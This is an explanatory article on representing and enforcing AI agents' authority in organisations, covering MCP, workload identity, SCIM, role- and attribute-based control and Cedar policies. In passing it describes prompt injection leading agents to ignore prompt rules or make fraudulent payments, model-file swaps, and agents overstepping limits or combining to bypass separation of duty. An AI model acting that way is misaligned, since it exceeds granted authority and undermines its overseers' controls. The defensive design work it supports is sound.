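# Representing authority, delegation and revocation for software agents in organisations

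## An agent's authority: the basic terms and a working example

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to an organisation's systems. It was developed for staff and for programs that run the same steps every time, but organisations now also give access to agents. An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. Many agents use a language model to choose their actions, and they can query a customer database, close a support ticket or deploy a new version of a program. An organisation that allows this must state what each agent may do, for whom and until when, precisely enough for a machine to check the statement while the agent works.

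### From a model's choice to a changed system

A language model by itself only produces text. The text has an effect when the program around the model treats part of it as a request to run a tool, a function offered by another system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools, and its *Tools* (2026) describes the sequence of steps. A client, the program that connects the model to other systems, requests a list of tools from a server. Each entry in the list has a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, the client sends the call, and the server runs the function and returns a result. The client passes the result to the model, which may then pick another tool. For a software release, the call might name a tool `deploy`, with "payments" and "production" as its arguments, and production would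 not change until the server acted on that call.

Both the server and the client can stop a call to `deploy`. The server can leave `deploy` off the list it sends to callers who lack the right to use it, but this only limits what the model sees, so the server still has to check any call that arrives. The client can show the call to a person and wait for consent. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but clients don't have to comply. People also tire of approving calls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts overuse of such approvals among the poor practices that early agent projects fall back on, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*.

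A gateway between client and server can refuse the call in transit. The July 2026 version of the protocol puts the tool's name in a header outside the message body, so a gateway can authorize a call without reading the rest (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The name is not enough for a release, because `deploy` covers both a rehearsal system and the live one. The server's designer would have to either mark the environment argument for copying into a header too, which the specification allows, or offer a separate tool for each system. The server itself can then refuse the call or reply that it needs further input, such as a confirmation, before it goes ahead. The deployment system behind the server may have its own check.

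These checks differ in strength. An instruction in the model's prompt ("never deploy on a Sunday") works only as far as the model follows it, and hostile text in a file the agent reads may cause the model to ignore it. A check at the gateway or the server works regardless of what the model writes, provided every route to production runs through it. NIST's design tenets of October 2026 are based on the same distinction, separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. MCP requires servers to implement access controls, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes its authorization scheme optional. Using MCP therefore does not guarantee that any such check exists, and an organisation has to find out what each server actually does.

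### Who is asking, and may it?

A check on a call involves three questions that people often confuse. Identification establishes which agent the caller claims to be. Authentication tests that claim, usually with a credential such as a cryptographic key or a certificate. Authorization determines whether the agent may take this action on this resource now. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the concept paper for NIST's project on the subject, lists open problems under each: what metadata an agent's identity needs, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how an agent proves its authority for a specific action.

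A genuine certificate settles the first two questions but not the third. If an agent may deploy only in office hours, its request to deploy at two in the morning should be refused even if it proves its identity. Keeping the third question separate also helps when authentication fails, because a thief who uses the agent's certificate to pass as the agent gets only the agent's permissions.

Much of the vocabulary for the third question is fifty years old. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defined a principal as the entity that receives authorizations and is therefore the unit of accountability. Agents require two terms in place of that one, because the party that acts and the party that answers for the act are often different. The principal is the person, organisation or system on whose authority an agent acts. The subject is the entity, usually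 an agent, whose request awaits a decision. A resource is anything the organisation protects, such as a file, a database, a service or an account, and a permission is the right to perform a given action on a given resource. A grant is the recorded act of giving a permission to a subject, with its conditions and end date. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS, also applies "principal" to the agent that makes the request in its *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

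Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor carries. Later designs split the guard's job between a policy decision point, which determines whether the organisation's policy permits a request, and a policy enforcement point, which allows or blocks the request accordingly. One decision point can serve many enforcement points, so the organisation can write a rule once and change it in one place.

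Where the enforcement point sits matters as much as the rule it enforces. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares an enforcement point to an airport checkpoint. Everyone who has passed through to the boarding area counts as trusted, and the checkpoint can do nothing more about them. Similarly, an enforcement point at the edge of a company network would leave an agent free to move among all the services inside. An enforcement point directly in front of the deployment service can examine each deployment.

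Most of what follows relies on two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. The first is default denial, which means the system refuses everything that no grant permits. They called it fail-safe defaults and credited it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. They argued that a forgotten permission gets noticed because a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition lets access through and may go unnoticed. A forgotten prohibition is worse with an agent than with a member of staff, because an agent looking for a way to finish its task may try actions that no employee would think of.

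The second principle is least privilege, which means that a subject should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and also because it leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for agents when nobody can fully predict their actions at the time of deployment. One workable answer is to limit the effects an agent can have without prescribing its steps. For example, a release agent can be restricted to deploying the one service in its charge, even if nobody knows in what order it will read logs, rerun tests and retry. The agent can still do damage within that limit, such as by deploying a bad version of that service.

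Another principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by storing the results of earlier checks, since a stored approval can still be used after the authority behind it has ended.

### Why agents strain the old arrangements

Access arrangements for staff and fixed programs rest on assumptions listed by the Coalition for Secure AI: long-lived identities, coarse roles and a single login that stays valid for the whole session. (A role is a named job to which an organisation attaches permissions.) These assumptions don't suit agents well. Agents choose their own steps, so the person who gives them access cannot review those steps beforehand. In one of the coalition's scenarios, a support agent combines a customer database, a knowledge base and an email tool in a way nobody anticipated, and sends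 personal records out of the company. Agents also act fast, and can repeat a mistake many times before anyone reads the log. One agent may serve several people or client companies. In another scenario, an analytics agent carries one client's data into a second client's workflow. Agents also start other agents, which then act on authority that someone granted two or three steps earlier.

These scenarios are illustrations, and the coalition gives no count of how often such things happen. The problems are also arguably not very new. In an August 2026 post on poor identity practices around agents, NIST described many of the challenges as the same ones that have troubled identity management for decades. Shared passwords and excessive rights were a problem long before language models. Agents mainly increase how much can go wrong through an old weakness before a person steps in, and how often authority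 passes from one party to the next.

### The release agent

Suppose a company runs a release agent that works for an engineer called Dana. From 1 to 31 March 2027, the agent may deploy the payments service to staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, at any time. It may deploy the service to production, the system customers use, on weekdays from 09:00 to 16:00 UTC, if the tests have passed and someone has approved a change ticket, the record of a proposed change. It may also read the service's logs. It may pass its permission to read logs, but not its permission to deploy, to a diagnostic agent that looks for the causes of faults. All these permissions expire at the end of 31 March, and Dana can revoke them sooner.

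The description contains three permissions, and they differ in more than the action. Broken into fields, they look like this:

| Field | Staging | Production | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| Subject | Release agent | Release agent | Release agent |
| Action | Deploy | Deploy | Read |
| Resource | Payments service in staging | Payments service in production | Logs of the payments service |
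| Condition | None | Weekday, 09:00–16:00 UTC; tests passed; change ticket approved | None |
| Period | 1–31 March 2027 | 1–31 March 2027 | 1–31 March 2027 |
| Right to delegate | No | No | Yes, to the diagnostic agent |
| Way of ending | Expiry, or earlier revocation by Dana | Expiry, or earlier revocation by Dana | Expiry, or earlier revocation by Dana |

On Tuesday 9 March at 11:00 UTC, the release agent requests permission to deploy to production. The enforcement point holds the call and sends its details to the decision point, which finds a matching grant, confirms the time, test result and ticket, and approves the request. The decision point denies the same request on Saturday 6 March. It also denies a request to deploy to staging on 1 April. No rule forbids that deployment, but the grant has expired, and the decision point denies by default any request that no grant covers.

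In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder gave an example similar to the production rule, access only on weekdays between nine and four, as a restriction that standard facilities did not provide. A file owner who wanted it had to write a special program and route all access through it. A fair first test of a modern policy language is whether it can state such a rule directly, along with the other seven fields.

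The Coalition for Secure AI evaluates authorization against four elements: principal, action, resource and conditions. These are enough to decide a single request, if the conditions include the period of the grant. The grantor, the right to delegate and the means of ending the grant matter over its life, when people leave, work passes to another agent or something goes wrong. They are easy to forget because the system appears to work well without them.

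### What a missing field costs

If the grant does not record who made it, nobody can tell whether that person was entitled to make it. If Dana moves to another team and loses her own right to deploy, nobody will know that the agent's permission came from her and needs to be reviewed.

An organisation that leaves out the subject usually lets the agent log in as Dana. The decision point then treats the agent's requests as Dana's and allows everything Dana may do. In the coalition's example of this failure, an agent reuses an operations engineer's credentials to change production settings and deploy unapproved software. The logs point to a shared identity, so an investigator cannot tell from them whether a person or a program took these actions.

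A permission that states no action, such as "access to the payments service", may come to include deleting the service, and one that states no resource, such as "may deploy", covers every service the company runs. The coalition's invoice agent has broad write access to the finance systems, so an attacker who plants instructions in its input can make it alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments. Presumably someone found it simpler to give the agent access to the whole system than to work out which records it needed.

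Without the condition, the agent would be allowed to deploy to production on a Friday night with failing tests, even if every component worked as designed. The test result and the ticket serve different purposes. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended locks that need two keys, so that no single accident or deception can open them. An approved ticket acts as a second key only if the agent cannot approve it itself.

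A missing period causes no visible harm in March, but in April, when the release is over, the agent still has its rights, and so does anyone who finds its credentials. The other habits NIST warned against in August, as quoted by Biometric Update, leave similar gaps. Credential sharing leaves out the subject, static tokens tend to leave out the period, and overly broad access leaves out the action or the resource.

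When a grant does not say whether the permission can be delegated, people read the omission in opposite ways. Under default denial, delegation is not allowed, so the diagnostic agent cannot read the logs it was built to read. Somebody under pressure to get the work done then gives it the release agent's own credential, which also lets it deploy to production. An explicit entry about delegation also helps answer Saltzer and Schroeder's question of whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X in any way. Answering it requires checking O'Hara's own permissions, who could give him access, and who could change the rules about giving it. For the payments logs, the list of possible readers has to include the diagnostic agent from the day Dana makes the grant, whether or not the release agent ever passes the permission on.

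If the grant can end only on its expiry date, Dana can discover on 10 March that the agent is misbehaving and have no agreed way to stop it for three weeks. Even with a right to revoke, she must decide what to do about work in progress. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that, with files, letting a user finish may be unacceptable once the owner knows the file is sensitive, while cutting the user off at once may cause serious disruption. The decision is harder with a deployment, since stopping halfway can leave some of the company's servers running the new version of the payments service and the rest running the old one.

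## Which agent is acting: identity, instance and role

The subject field of Dana's grant contains only the words "release agent". These could mean the software product that a vendor sells to many companies, or the configuration that Dana's company has deployed, which is that product with a particular model, prompt, set of tools and settings. They could also mean one running instance, such as the process that started at 10:58 on Tuesday, or a role, filled by whichever agent currently has the job of releasing the payments service.

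The distinction between identity, instance and role hardly matters for human staff, but an agent can run as a hundred copies at once, and someone can replace its model overnight while its credentials stay valid. The company therefore has to decide whether it is granting permissions to the identity, the instance or the role.

### What a permission should name

Suppose the company replaces the language model behind the release agent. If the permission is granted to the product, the new model can deploy to production immediately, although nobody has tested it there. If the permission is granted to the running instance, it ends with the old process, and Dana has to grant it again after every restart, even if nothing has changed. If it is granted to the configuration, it lapses, as she would want, because the agent is no longer the one she approved.

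The Coalition for Secure AI lists a hostile version of this case as a threat. An attacker replaces the approved model file, and the agent keeps running with the same credentials. The coalition suggests a signed manifest that records the model's identifier, version and provider. A separate service compares the loaded model with the manifest, and if they differ, the agent loses access to high-impact actions. This suits a model the company runs on its own machines. A company that rents its model over the internet cannot inspect the file, so it has to trust the version name the provider gives.

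Prompts and tools change more often than models. An engineer may reword the release agent's prompt several times a week, and a tool server can add a tool without anyone at the company touching the agent. If the permission specifies an exact configuration, including a hash (a short fingerprint) of the prompt, correcting a typo stops all deployments until somebody approves the new text. People would soon approve such changes without reading them. But if the permission specifies only the product, an agent that has just gained an email tool keeps every right it had before.

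A workable compromise is to require fresh approval when the model or tools change, but only record changes to the prompt's wording. The decision point checks the time, the test result and the ticket outside the model, so rewording the prompt cannot expand the agent's permissions. The distinction is rough, because deleting one sentence from a prompt can change how an agent uses the permissions it already has.

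Suppose the company starts a hundred copies of the release agent overnight to rehearse releases in staging. Giving each instance its own permission would take a hundred grants, most of them for processes that will be gone by morning. One permission for the configuration would cover them all. But if all the copies log in under one name and one of them breaks staging, nobody can tell which one did it, and Dana cannot stop that copy without stopping the other ninety-nine.

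None of the four meanings works in every case, but role, configuration and instance work together. The permission can name a role, which an administrator assigns to a configuration with a lasting name and a recorded version. The assignment lapses when the model or the tools change. Each instance gets its own credential, so that readers of the log can tell the copies apart. The product should hold no permissions, because other teams and companies may also run it.

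The coalition's own advice is to give each agent an identity that lasts across tasks, with code and model versions recorded against it, and to give each running instance a short-lived identity. Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity metadata should be fixed or change with the task. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a reply from a company that sells digital identity software, recommends a long-lived identity for attribution and separate permissions that last only for a task or session.

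### How a running instance proves its identity

An agent's name is only a claim until something backs it, and the simplest backing is a password or an API key in the agent's configuration file. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, call fixed API keys an antipattern for agents because the keys tend to remain valid for a long time, are hard to replace, and work for anyone who copies them. Storing a key also leaves open how the process showed it was entitled to that key.

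SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives names and certificates to workloads. It relies on the machine and its operating system to confirm a process's identity. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software that runs for a specific purpose, possibly as several instances. SPIRE implements SPIFFE with a central server and a helper program on each machine. The helper is called an "agent" in SPIRE, but it has nothing to do with AI agents, so "helper" is the clearer word.

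SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out how a process gets its certificate. For the release agent, the steps would be these:

1. An administrator creates a registration entry on the server. The entry pairs an identifier, say `spiffe://corp.example/release/payments`, with the properties a process must have to receive it, such as the user account it runs under or the label that the company's scheduling system gave it.
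2. The helper starts and proves which machine it is on, a step called node attestation. On Amazon's cloud, it sends the server an identity document for that machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon. A machine elsewhere can use a key in a security chip.
3. The server gives the helper a certificate of its own, along with the registration entries for workloads that may run on that machine.
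4. The helper requests a certificate for each of those workloads. The server signs the certificates, and the helper stores them.
5. The release agent starts and asks the helper for its certificate, without presenting a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties. This is workload attestation.
6. The helper compares the properties with the registration entries and hands over the matching certificate. The release agent presents it to the deployment service, which verifies the server's signature.

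The checks therefore cover both the machine and the process, which CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* calls the node level and the process level. Someone who copies the agent's program onto a laptop gets no certificate, because the laptop fails the check in step 2.

Kasselman and colleagues want every agent credential to have an expiry time, and they recommend short lifetimes with automatic renewal. A stolen certificate then soon stops working. Each renewal is also a chance to recheck the agent, which can include checking its software, configuration and environment. The results can affect whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier the credential contains and how long it lasts. The checks could detect a swapped model at the next renewal, but only if someone has built one that examines the model.

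SPIRE's standard checks inspect the process, where much of what makes up an agent is not visible. If the release agent fetches its prompt from a database when it starts, the process looks the same whatever the prompt contains. If two agents run inside one process, they share a certificate, and the deployment service cannot tell them apart. A company could write its own SPIRE plugin to check a model manifest.

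Kasselman and colleagues also insist that the language model never has access to the credentials. The program around the model holds the key and uses it to make calls. Hostile text in a log file therefore can't make the model print the key, though it may still lead the agent to request a harmful call, which the program then signs.

*Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) defines an identifier as a web-style address with two parts: a trust domain, usually the organisation's domain name, and a path. The path can be a random string, the name of a role, a role with an instance number, or a role with a hash of the code. The issuer decides how specific each identifier is. Instances may share an identifier if the organisation means to treat them as one workload in authentication, authorization and auditing alike. The hundred overnight copies need the same permissions but separate log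 entries, so their paths should include an instance number.

Rosomakho and Salowey advise against matching identifiers by prefix unless the policy explicitly provides for it. To avoid listing each instance number, a policy writer might permit every identifier that starts with `/release/payments/`. If somebody later registered an experimental tool at `/release/payments/sandbox`, that rule would let it deploy to production. Rosomakho and Salowey also advise against giving a retired identifier to a different workload, which could inherit its predecessor's permissions and confuse the audit trail.

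### The state of the standards: WIMSE and SCIM

Rosomakho and Salowey wrote their draft for WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. SPIFFE identifiers already fit the draft's format, so a company that uses SPIFFE now should not have to rename its agents later.

None of the group's seven drafts had become a standard by the time the group met in Vienna in July 2026. According to IETF's *Welcome and Chair Updates* (2026), the draft on workload credentials was in last call, a final round of comments, and one on current practices was under review by an area director. The architecture draft was less far along, and the last slide of Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig's *IETF 126 WISME Architecture* still has a question mark after the working group's last call. But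 the group had revised six of the seven drafts since the spring, judging by the version numbers in IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, a document list from April.

The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues has less standing than any of these. The group held a separate meeting on it in June, and the chairs reported a lively discussion but no call for adoption, because they wanted to finish existing work first. It was one of eight proposals for new work on the Vienna agenda. People at Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies wrote it, so it is a fair guide to what large suppliers may build, but the IETF has not endorsed it.

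A certificate proves who is calling, but many services can't give the caller rights until it has an account. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts in other systems. When Dana joined the company, a SCIM message from the staff directory could have created her account in the deployment service. *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new type of record, Agent, alongside the existing one for users. An agent could then join groups and receive roles much as a member of staff does.

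The proposed record is minimal. It must have a display name, a unique user name and a flag that marks the agent as active or inactive. A description and a list of owners are optional, and the draft's sample record, for a tour guides' agent, has no owner. An owner may be a person, a group or another agent, and the schema does not prevent two agents from owning each other. The schema has no field for the model, the tools or an end date. Kushwaha (2026), who also considers the schema minimal, proposes adding governance data such as a fuller set of lifecycle states.

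This work is also at an early stage. The draft by Wahl and colleagues is a submission by four individuals and will expire on 7 December 2026 unless they renew it. It follows two earlier proposed schemas. Wahl's *System for Cross-domain Identity Management* (2025) had an expiry date in February 2026, and Abbey and Cohen's *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (2025) expired that April. A company that builds on the current version should expect to change its field names at least once.

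Booth and colleagues point out that SCIM does not authenticate anyone. If the deployment service has a SCIM record for the release agent and receives a SPIRE certificate from a caller, it still needs a way to link the two. The Agent schema has no field reserved for a SPIFFE identifier, so the company has to store that link elsewhere, most naturally in its own register.

### What a register of agents should record

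A register is the organisation's list of its agents and the facts it needs to govern them. The coalition's version contains identifiers and versions, the runtime identities each agent may use, its lifecycle state, an owner with contact details, and a risk tier. SpruceID would add the agent's permitted capabilities and a chain of delegation that leads back to a responsible legal person. For the release agent, a register that covers all this might look as follows:

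| Entry | Release agent | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Name and identifier | payments-release; `spiffe://corp.example/release/payments` | Connects accounts, certificates and log entries |
| Owner | A named manager in release engineering, with a deputy | Approves changes and answers for the agent |
| Principal | Dana | Shows whose authority the agent uses |
| Approved configuration | Model, version and provider; tool list; signer of the code; hash of the prompt | Exposes a swapped model or an added tool |
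| Permitted location | The company's release machines | Supplies the properties for SPIRE to check |
| Roles | Releaser for the payments service | Shows what the agent may do |
| May pass authority to | Diagnostic agent, for reading logs only | Shows who else may gain access |
| Risk tier | High, because it can change production | Sets how strict the checks are |
| State and dates | Active from 1 March 2027; ends 31 March | Prompts a review or removal |

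The owner and the principal may be the same person, but the roles differ. Dana, as principal, can say whether she wanted a particular release. The owner decides whether the agent should have a new model, and responds if it misbehaves while Dana is on holiday. If the owner leaves the company, the register should require either a new owner or the agent's suspension. A department makes a poor owner because everyone in it can assume that somebody else is watching the agent. If one agent owns another, the chain of ownership should end at a person, though the SCIM draft doesn't require this.

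The coalition wants every agent in the register, however harmless, and uses risk only to decide how strict the controls should be. It also makes finding and registering agents the first phase of any programme. A register cannot show an agent that nobody entered, such as a script that an engineer runs with her own password. The company can reduce the number of such agents by issuing certificates only to registered ones, but this works only where services require certificates.

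### Roles in the NIST model

Role-based access control gives users their permissions through roles. Ravi Sandhu, David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn brought several competing versions together in *The NIST Model for Role-Based Access Control* (2000), which led to the US standard INCITS 359. The standard defines a user as a human being for simplicity, while acknowledging that the idea extends to machines and autonomous agents. With that extension, the release agent fits into its sets like this:

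| Element | Meaning | Release example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Those who can hold roles | release-agent; Ben, an engineer |
| Roles | Named jobs | log-reader, stager, releaser, approver |
| Permissions | Pairs of an operation and an object | (read, logs); (deploy, staging); (deploy, production); (approve, ticket) |
| Permission assignment, PA | Pairs of a permission and a role | Read logs to log-reader; deploy to staging to stager; deploy to production to releaser; approve tickets to approver |
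| User assignment, UA | Pairs of a user and a role | (release-agent, releaser); (Ben, approver) |
| Role hierarchy | An order in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones | releaser ≥ stager ≥ log-reader |
| Sessions | Periods of activity, each belonging to one user, with some of that user's roles switched on | One for each running instance |

Both assignments are many-to-many, so a user can hold several roles and a role can have several users. They are also independent of each other. If the company moves the logs to a new system, it changes one pair in PA without changing UA. If another agent takes over releases, the company changes one pair in UA.

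The system permits a request in session *s* for operation *op* on object *ob* if *s* has an active role *r* and PA assigns the permission (*op*, *ob*) to *r* or to a role below *r* in the hierarchy. On Tuesday 9 March the release agent runs with releaser active. PA assigns that role the permission to deploy to production, so the system permits the agent's request to do so. Releaser inherits from stager and log-reader, so the same instance can also deploy to staging and read the logs.

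Sessions suit agents well, even though the model was written with people in mind. Each of the hundred overnight copies can run as a session of the one user release-agent, with only the stager role active. The copies can then deploy to staging and read logs but can't touch production, although release-agent is entitled to. The company doesn't need a hundred grants for this, but something other than the agent has to decide which roles each copy may activate, because an agent that picks its own roles can activate the releaser role.

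### Separation of duty

The standard has two kinds of constraint that can keep the release agent from approving its own change ticket. Each consists of a set of roles and a number *n* of at least two. Under static separation of duty, no user may hold *n* or more roles from the set. Under dynamic separation of duty, a user may hold them all, but no session may have *n* or more of them active at once.

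For the release, the set is {releaser, approver} and *n* is 2. Under the static version, no user can hold both roles. Under the dynamic version, an engineer on a small team could release one day and approve on another, as long as she never did both in the same session.

Dynamic separation is a weak protection against agents. If the user release-agent held both roles, one copy could open a ticket and another could approve it in a separate session, without either session breaking the rule. A person could do the same by logging in twice, but only deliberately, whereas two copies of an agent may do it just because each is trying to finish its task. Static separation prevents this because it bars the agent, and therefore every copy of it, from holding both roles.

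Static separation has a gap too. Suppose Dana holds approver and her agent holds releaser. They are different users, so the constraint is satisfied, yet one person controls both keys. The company would need a rule that a ticket's approver can be neither the agent's principal nor its owner, and a system can enforce that only by looking them up in the register. Giving approver to a second agent has a similar weakness. The coalition warns that agents can pass data or calls to each other to do together what neither could do alone. Two agents on the same model might also be manipulated by the same planted text. The second key should therefore stay with a person such as Ben, who neither owns the agent nor works through it.

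### Where roles fail

Roles can record the subject, action and resource in Dana's grant, but not the grantor, the change ticket, the end date or the right to pass on log access. An administrator can end a permission by deleting a pair. An extension to the model can switch roles on and off on a schedule, which handles the office hours but not the test result. An administrator could assign log-reader directly to the diagnostic agent, but the record would then show only the administrator's decision, and not that the agent's access depends on the release agent's.

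The number of roles is a second difficulty. If the company runs forty services and wants separate roles on each for reading logs, deploying to staging and deploying to production, it needs 120 roles. Splitting production deployment into office-hours and emergency roles raises the total to 160. The hierarchy makes these roles easier to define, but it doesn't reduce their number. If the company instead creates a single releaser role for all forty services, the payments agent can deploy thirty-nine services it has nothing to do with.

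Human staff create this problem too, but many of them can share one role. A bank with five hundred tellers needs to define the teller role only once. An agent is often the only holder of its job, and a role with one holder and one task saves no work compared with a direct grant. It also adds a name that somebody must later review. When agents start other agents for a task of a few minutes, the role may well remain after its only user is gone.

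The usual solution is to keep the number of roles small and use rules to check the details of each request. In the coalition's invoice example, the payment service checks that the caller has the invoice-agent role, then checks the amount and the supplier against limits. Similarly, the release agent could hold a general releaser role, with a rule that it can deploy only the service in its register entry. Forty agents could then share one role without gaining access to each other's services.

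### A third kind of identity?

Most organisations already manage two kinds of identity. Staff have accounts tied to their employment, and programs, which usually run fixed steps for years, have service accounts. The coalition holds that agents must be a third kind because they may exist only for one task, behave unpredictably, and often act at the end of a long chain of delegation. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) also aims at independent identities for AI agents. SpruceID, which sells identity wallets for agents, argues that the unpredictability of agents calls for a fundamentally different security model.

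A company cannot enforce "no agent may approve a change ticket" unless its systems can tell that a subject is an agent. They cannot apply the rule if the release agent logs in as Dana or under a service account that looks like any other. Distinguishing agents from people is one of the aims that Booth and colleagues set for NIST's project.

Kasselman and colleagues take the opposite view, under the heading "Agents are workloads". To them, an agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and some tools until it reaches a stopping point. Like other programs, it needs an identifier, a credential and a check on what it may do, and standards for all three exist. They worry that groups working in isolation will reinvent these mechanisms in incompatible forms. They have a good point about several of the supposed novelties, since programs in the cloud already start and vanish within minutes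 and call one another in long chains. Unpredictability is the one real difference on the list, and tighter permissions help with it, while a new kind of certificate does not.

The boundary of a third kind would also be hard to draw. A nightly script that uses a model to summarise error messages is probably not an agent, but it may become one when somebody lets the model decide which service to restart. If agents face stricter rules than service accounts, teams will have a reason to describe their agents as scripts.

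The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. The coalition also advises against a separate identity system for agents, and Okta staff helped write both the workload draft and the SCIM draft, which adds an Agent type. The argument against a third kind is convincing for credentials, since SPIFFE can serve an agent as well as any other program, but there is a convincing case for it in accounts and registers, where a field that marks the subject as an agent lets the company write rules for agents and find the person responsible for each one. To keep that field accurate, the company can base it on a fact that an engineer can check, such as whether a model's output determines which action the program takes next.

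## Conditions and time limits on a permission

A field that marks a subject as an agent is an attribute, meaning a recorded property that a policy can test. The test result, the state of the change ticket and the time of day are also attributes, but roles could not represent them. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014, NIST Special Publication 800-162) defines attribute-based access control as a method that grants or denies a request according to the attributes of the subject and the object (its term for a resource), conditions in the environment, and policies that refer to all of these.

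### From attributes to a decision

An attribute is a name with a value, such as `service = payments`. The release agent's role and the service in its register entry are subject attributes. The service it wants to deploy, and whether that is the staging or the production copy, are resource attributes. The date, weekday and hour belong to neither, so they count as environment conditions. The test result and the ticket describe one particular release, and a designer can attach them to the resource or send them along with the request. A decision is then the value of a function:

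*decision = P(subject attributes, resource attributes, action, environment conditions)*

*P* is the policy, and its value is either permit or deny. The same inputs always give the same result. The agent's justification for a deployment is not an input, so a persuasive argument cannot change the result.

In this scheme, a role is one more subject attribute. The rule that lets forty agents share one releaser role is therefore already attribute-based, and it covers a new agent as soon as somebody registers the agent correctly.

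If somebody makes a mistake in the register, the release agent can deploy the wrong service. When a resource's owner keeps a plain list of permitted users, the resource's security depends mainly on that owner. Hu and colleagues show that under attribute-based access control (ABAC) it also depends on everyone who issues an attribute. Attributes come from components that they call policy information points. For the release agent, these are the register, the test system and the ticket system, so a bug in the ticket system could now put an unapproved version into production.

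ABAC also makes it harder to answer Saltzer and Schroeder's question about who can access file X. Hu and colleagues note that the file's owner might have to simulate a request for every known subject, and with time conditions the answer would change from hour to hour. They also say that ABAC costs more to build and maintain than simpler systems and does not suit every access problem. Dana's permission to read logs has no conditions apart from its dates, so a short list of permitted agents would be enough for it, but not for the production rule.

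### The production rule in Cedar

A policy language gives *P* a written form that a machine can evaluate. Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which also uses it to control agents' tool calls in its Bedrock AgentCore service. A Cedar policy has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that specifies the principal, action and resource, and conditions, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. Cedar's `principal` is the subject, so here it means the release agent and not Dana. Her production rule could look like this:

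```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payments-release",
  action == Action::"deploy",
  resource == Service::"payments-production"
)
when {
  context.now >= datetime("2027-03-01T00:00:00Z") &&
  context.now < datetime("2027-04-01T00:00:00Z") &&
  context.weekday <= 5 &&
  context.now.toTime() >= duration("9h") &&
  context.now.toTime() < duration("16h") &&
  context.testsPassed &&
  context has ticket && context.ticket.status == "approved"
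};
```

The `context` is a record of facts that arrives with each request, and the company chooses the names in it. Cedar works through the conditions in order and stops at the first one that is false. Four requests, each with passing tests, give these results:

| Request | Period | Day and hour | Ticket | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 March, 11:00, ticket approved | True | True | True | Allow |
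| Saturday 6 March, 11:00, ticket approved | True | False | Not reached | Deny |
| Tuesday 9 March, 11:00, no ticket | True | True | False | Deny |
| Thursday 1 April, 11:00, ticket approved | False | Not reached | Not reached | Deny |

Cedar's *datetime extension* has methods to shift a time, measure the gap between two times, and extract the date or the time of day, but none that returns the day of the week. The enforcement point therefore has to work out the weekday and send it as a number, with Monday as 1. Checking the weekday doesn't exclude holidays, so the policy would allow a deployment on the morning of Good Friday, 26 March 2027, even if the whole office was on holiday. If Dana wants to allow deployments only when people are at work, she needs an attribute from the company calendar.

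Time zones cause a similar error because Cedar converts every datetime to UTC. In London, the 09:00 to 16:00 window matches local time until summer time begins on 28 March. For the last three days of the grant, it runs from 10:00 to 17:00 local time.

The end of a period is easy to get wrong by a day or a second. Cedar treats a date without a time as midnight at the start of that day, so "before 2027-03-31" would exclude all of 31 March. AWS's *時間型政策支援*, the Chinese edition of its guide to time-based policies, has a sample policy meant to allow refunds only in January 2025, but it requires a time before 23:59:59 on 31 January and so excludes the last second of the month. Using the first instant of the next month as the limit avoids both errors.

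A Cedar policy can therefore directly state the subject, action, resource, condition and period of Dana's grant, which are five of its eight fields. It can hold the grantor's name in an annotation, a label that has no effect on the decision. Dana would have to write the right to delegate as a separate policy for the diagnostic agent. To revoke the permission, somebody has to delete or change the policy, and a further rule must determine who may do so.

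### When rules conflict

Suppose the release manager freezes production from Monday 15 to Friday 19 March with a `forbid` policy for those dates. On Tuesday 16 March at 11:00, the agent makes a request that matches both Dana's permit and the manager's prohibition. Cedar denies it, because a matching `forbid` overrides any number of matching permits. Cedar also denies any request that matches no policy. The order of the policies doesn't affect the result, which AWS presents as part of the language's safety.

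The manager can thus stop all deployments without tracking down every grant. But if an urgent security fix needs deploying on Wednesday, adding a new permit won't allow it. The manager has to write the exception into the prohibition, with an `unless` clause for emergency releases.

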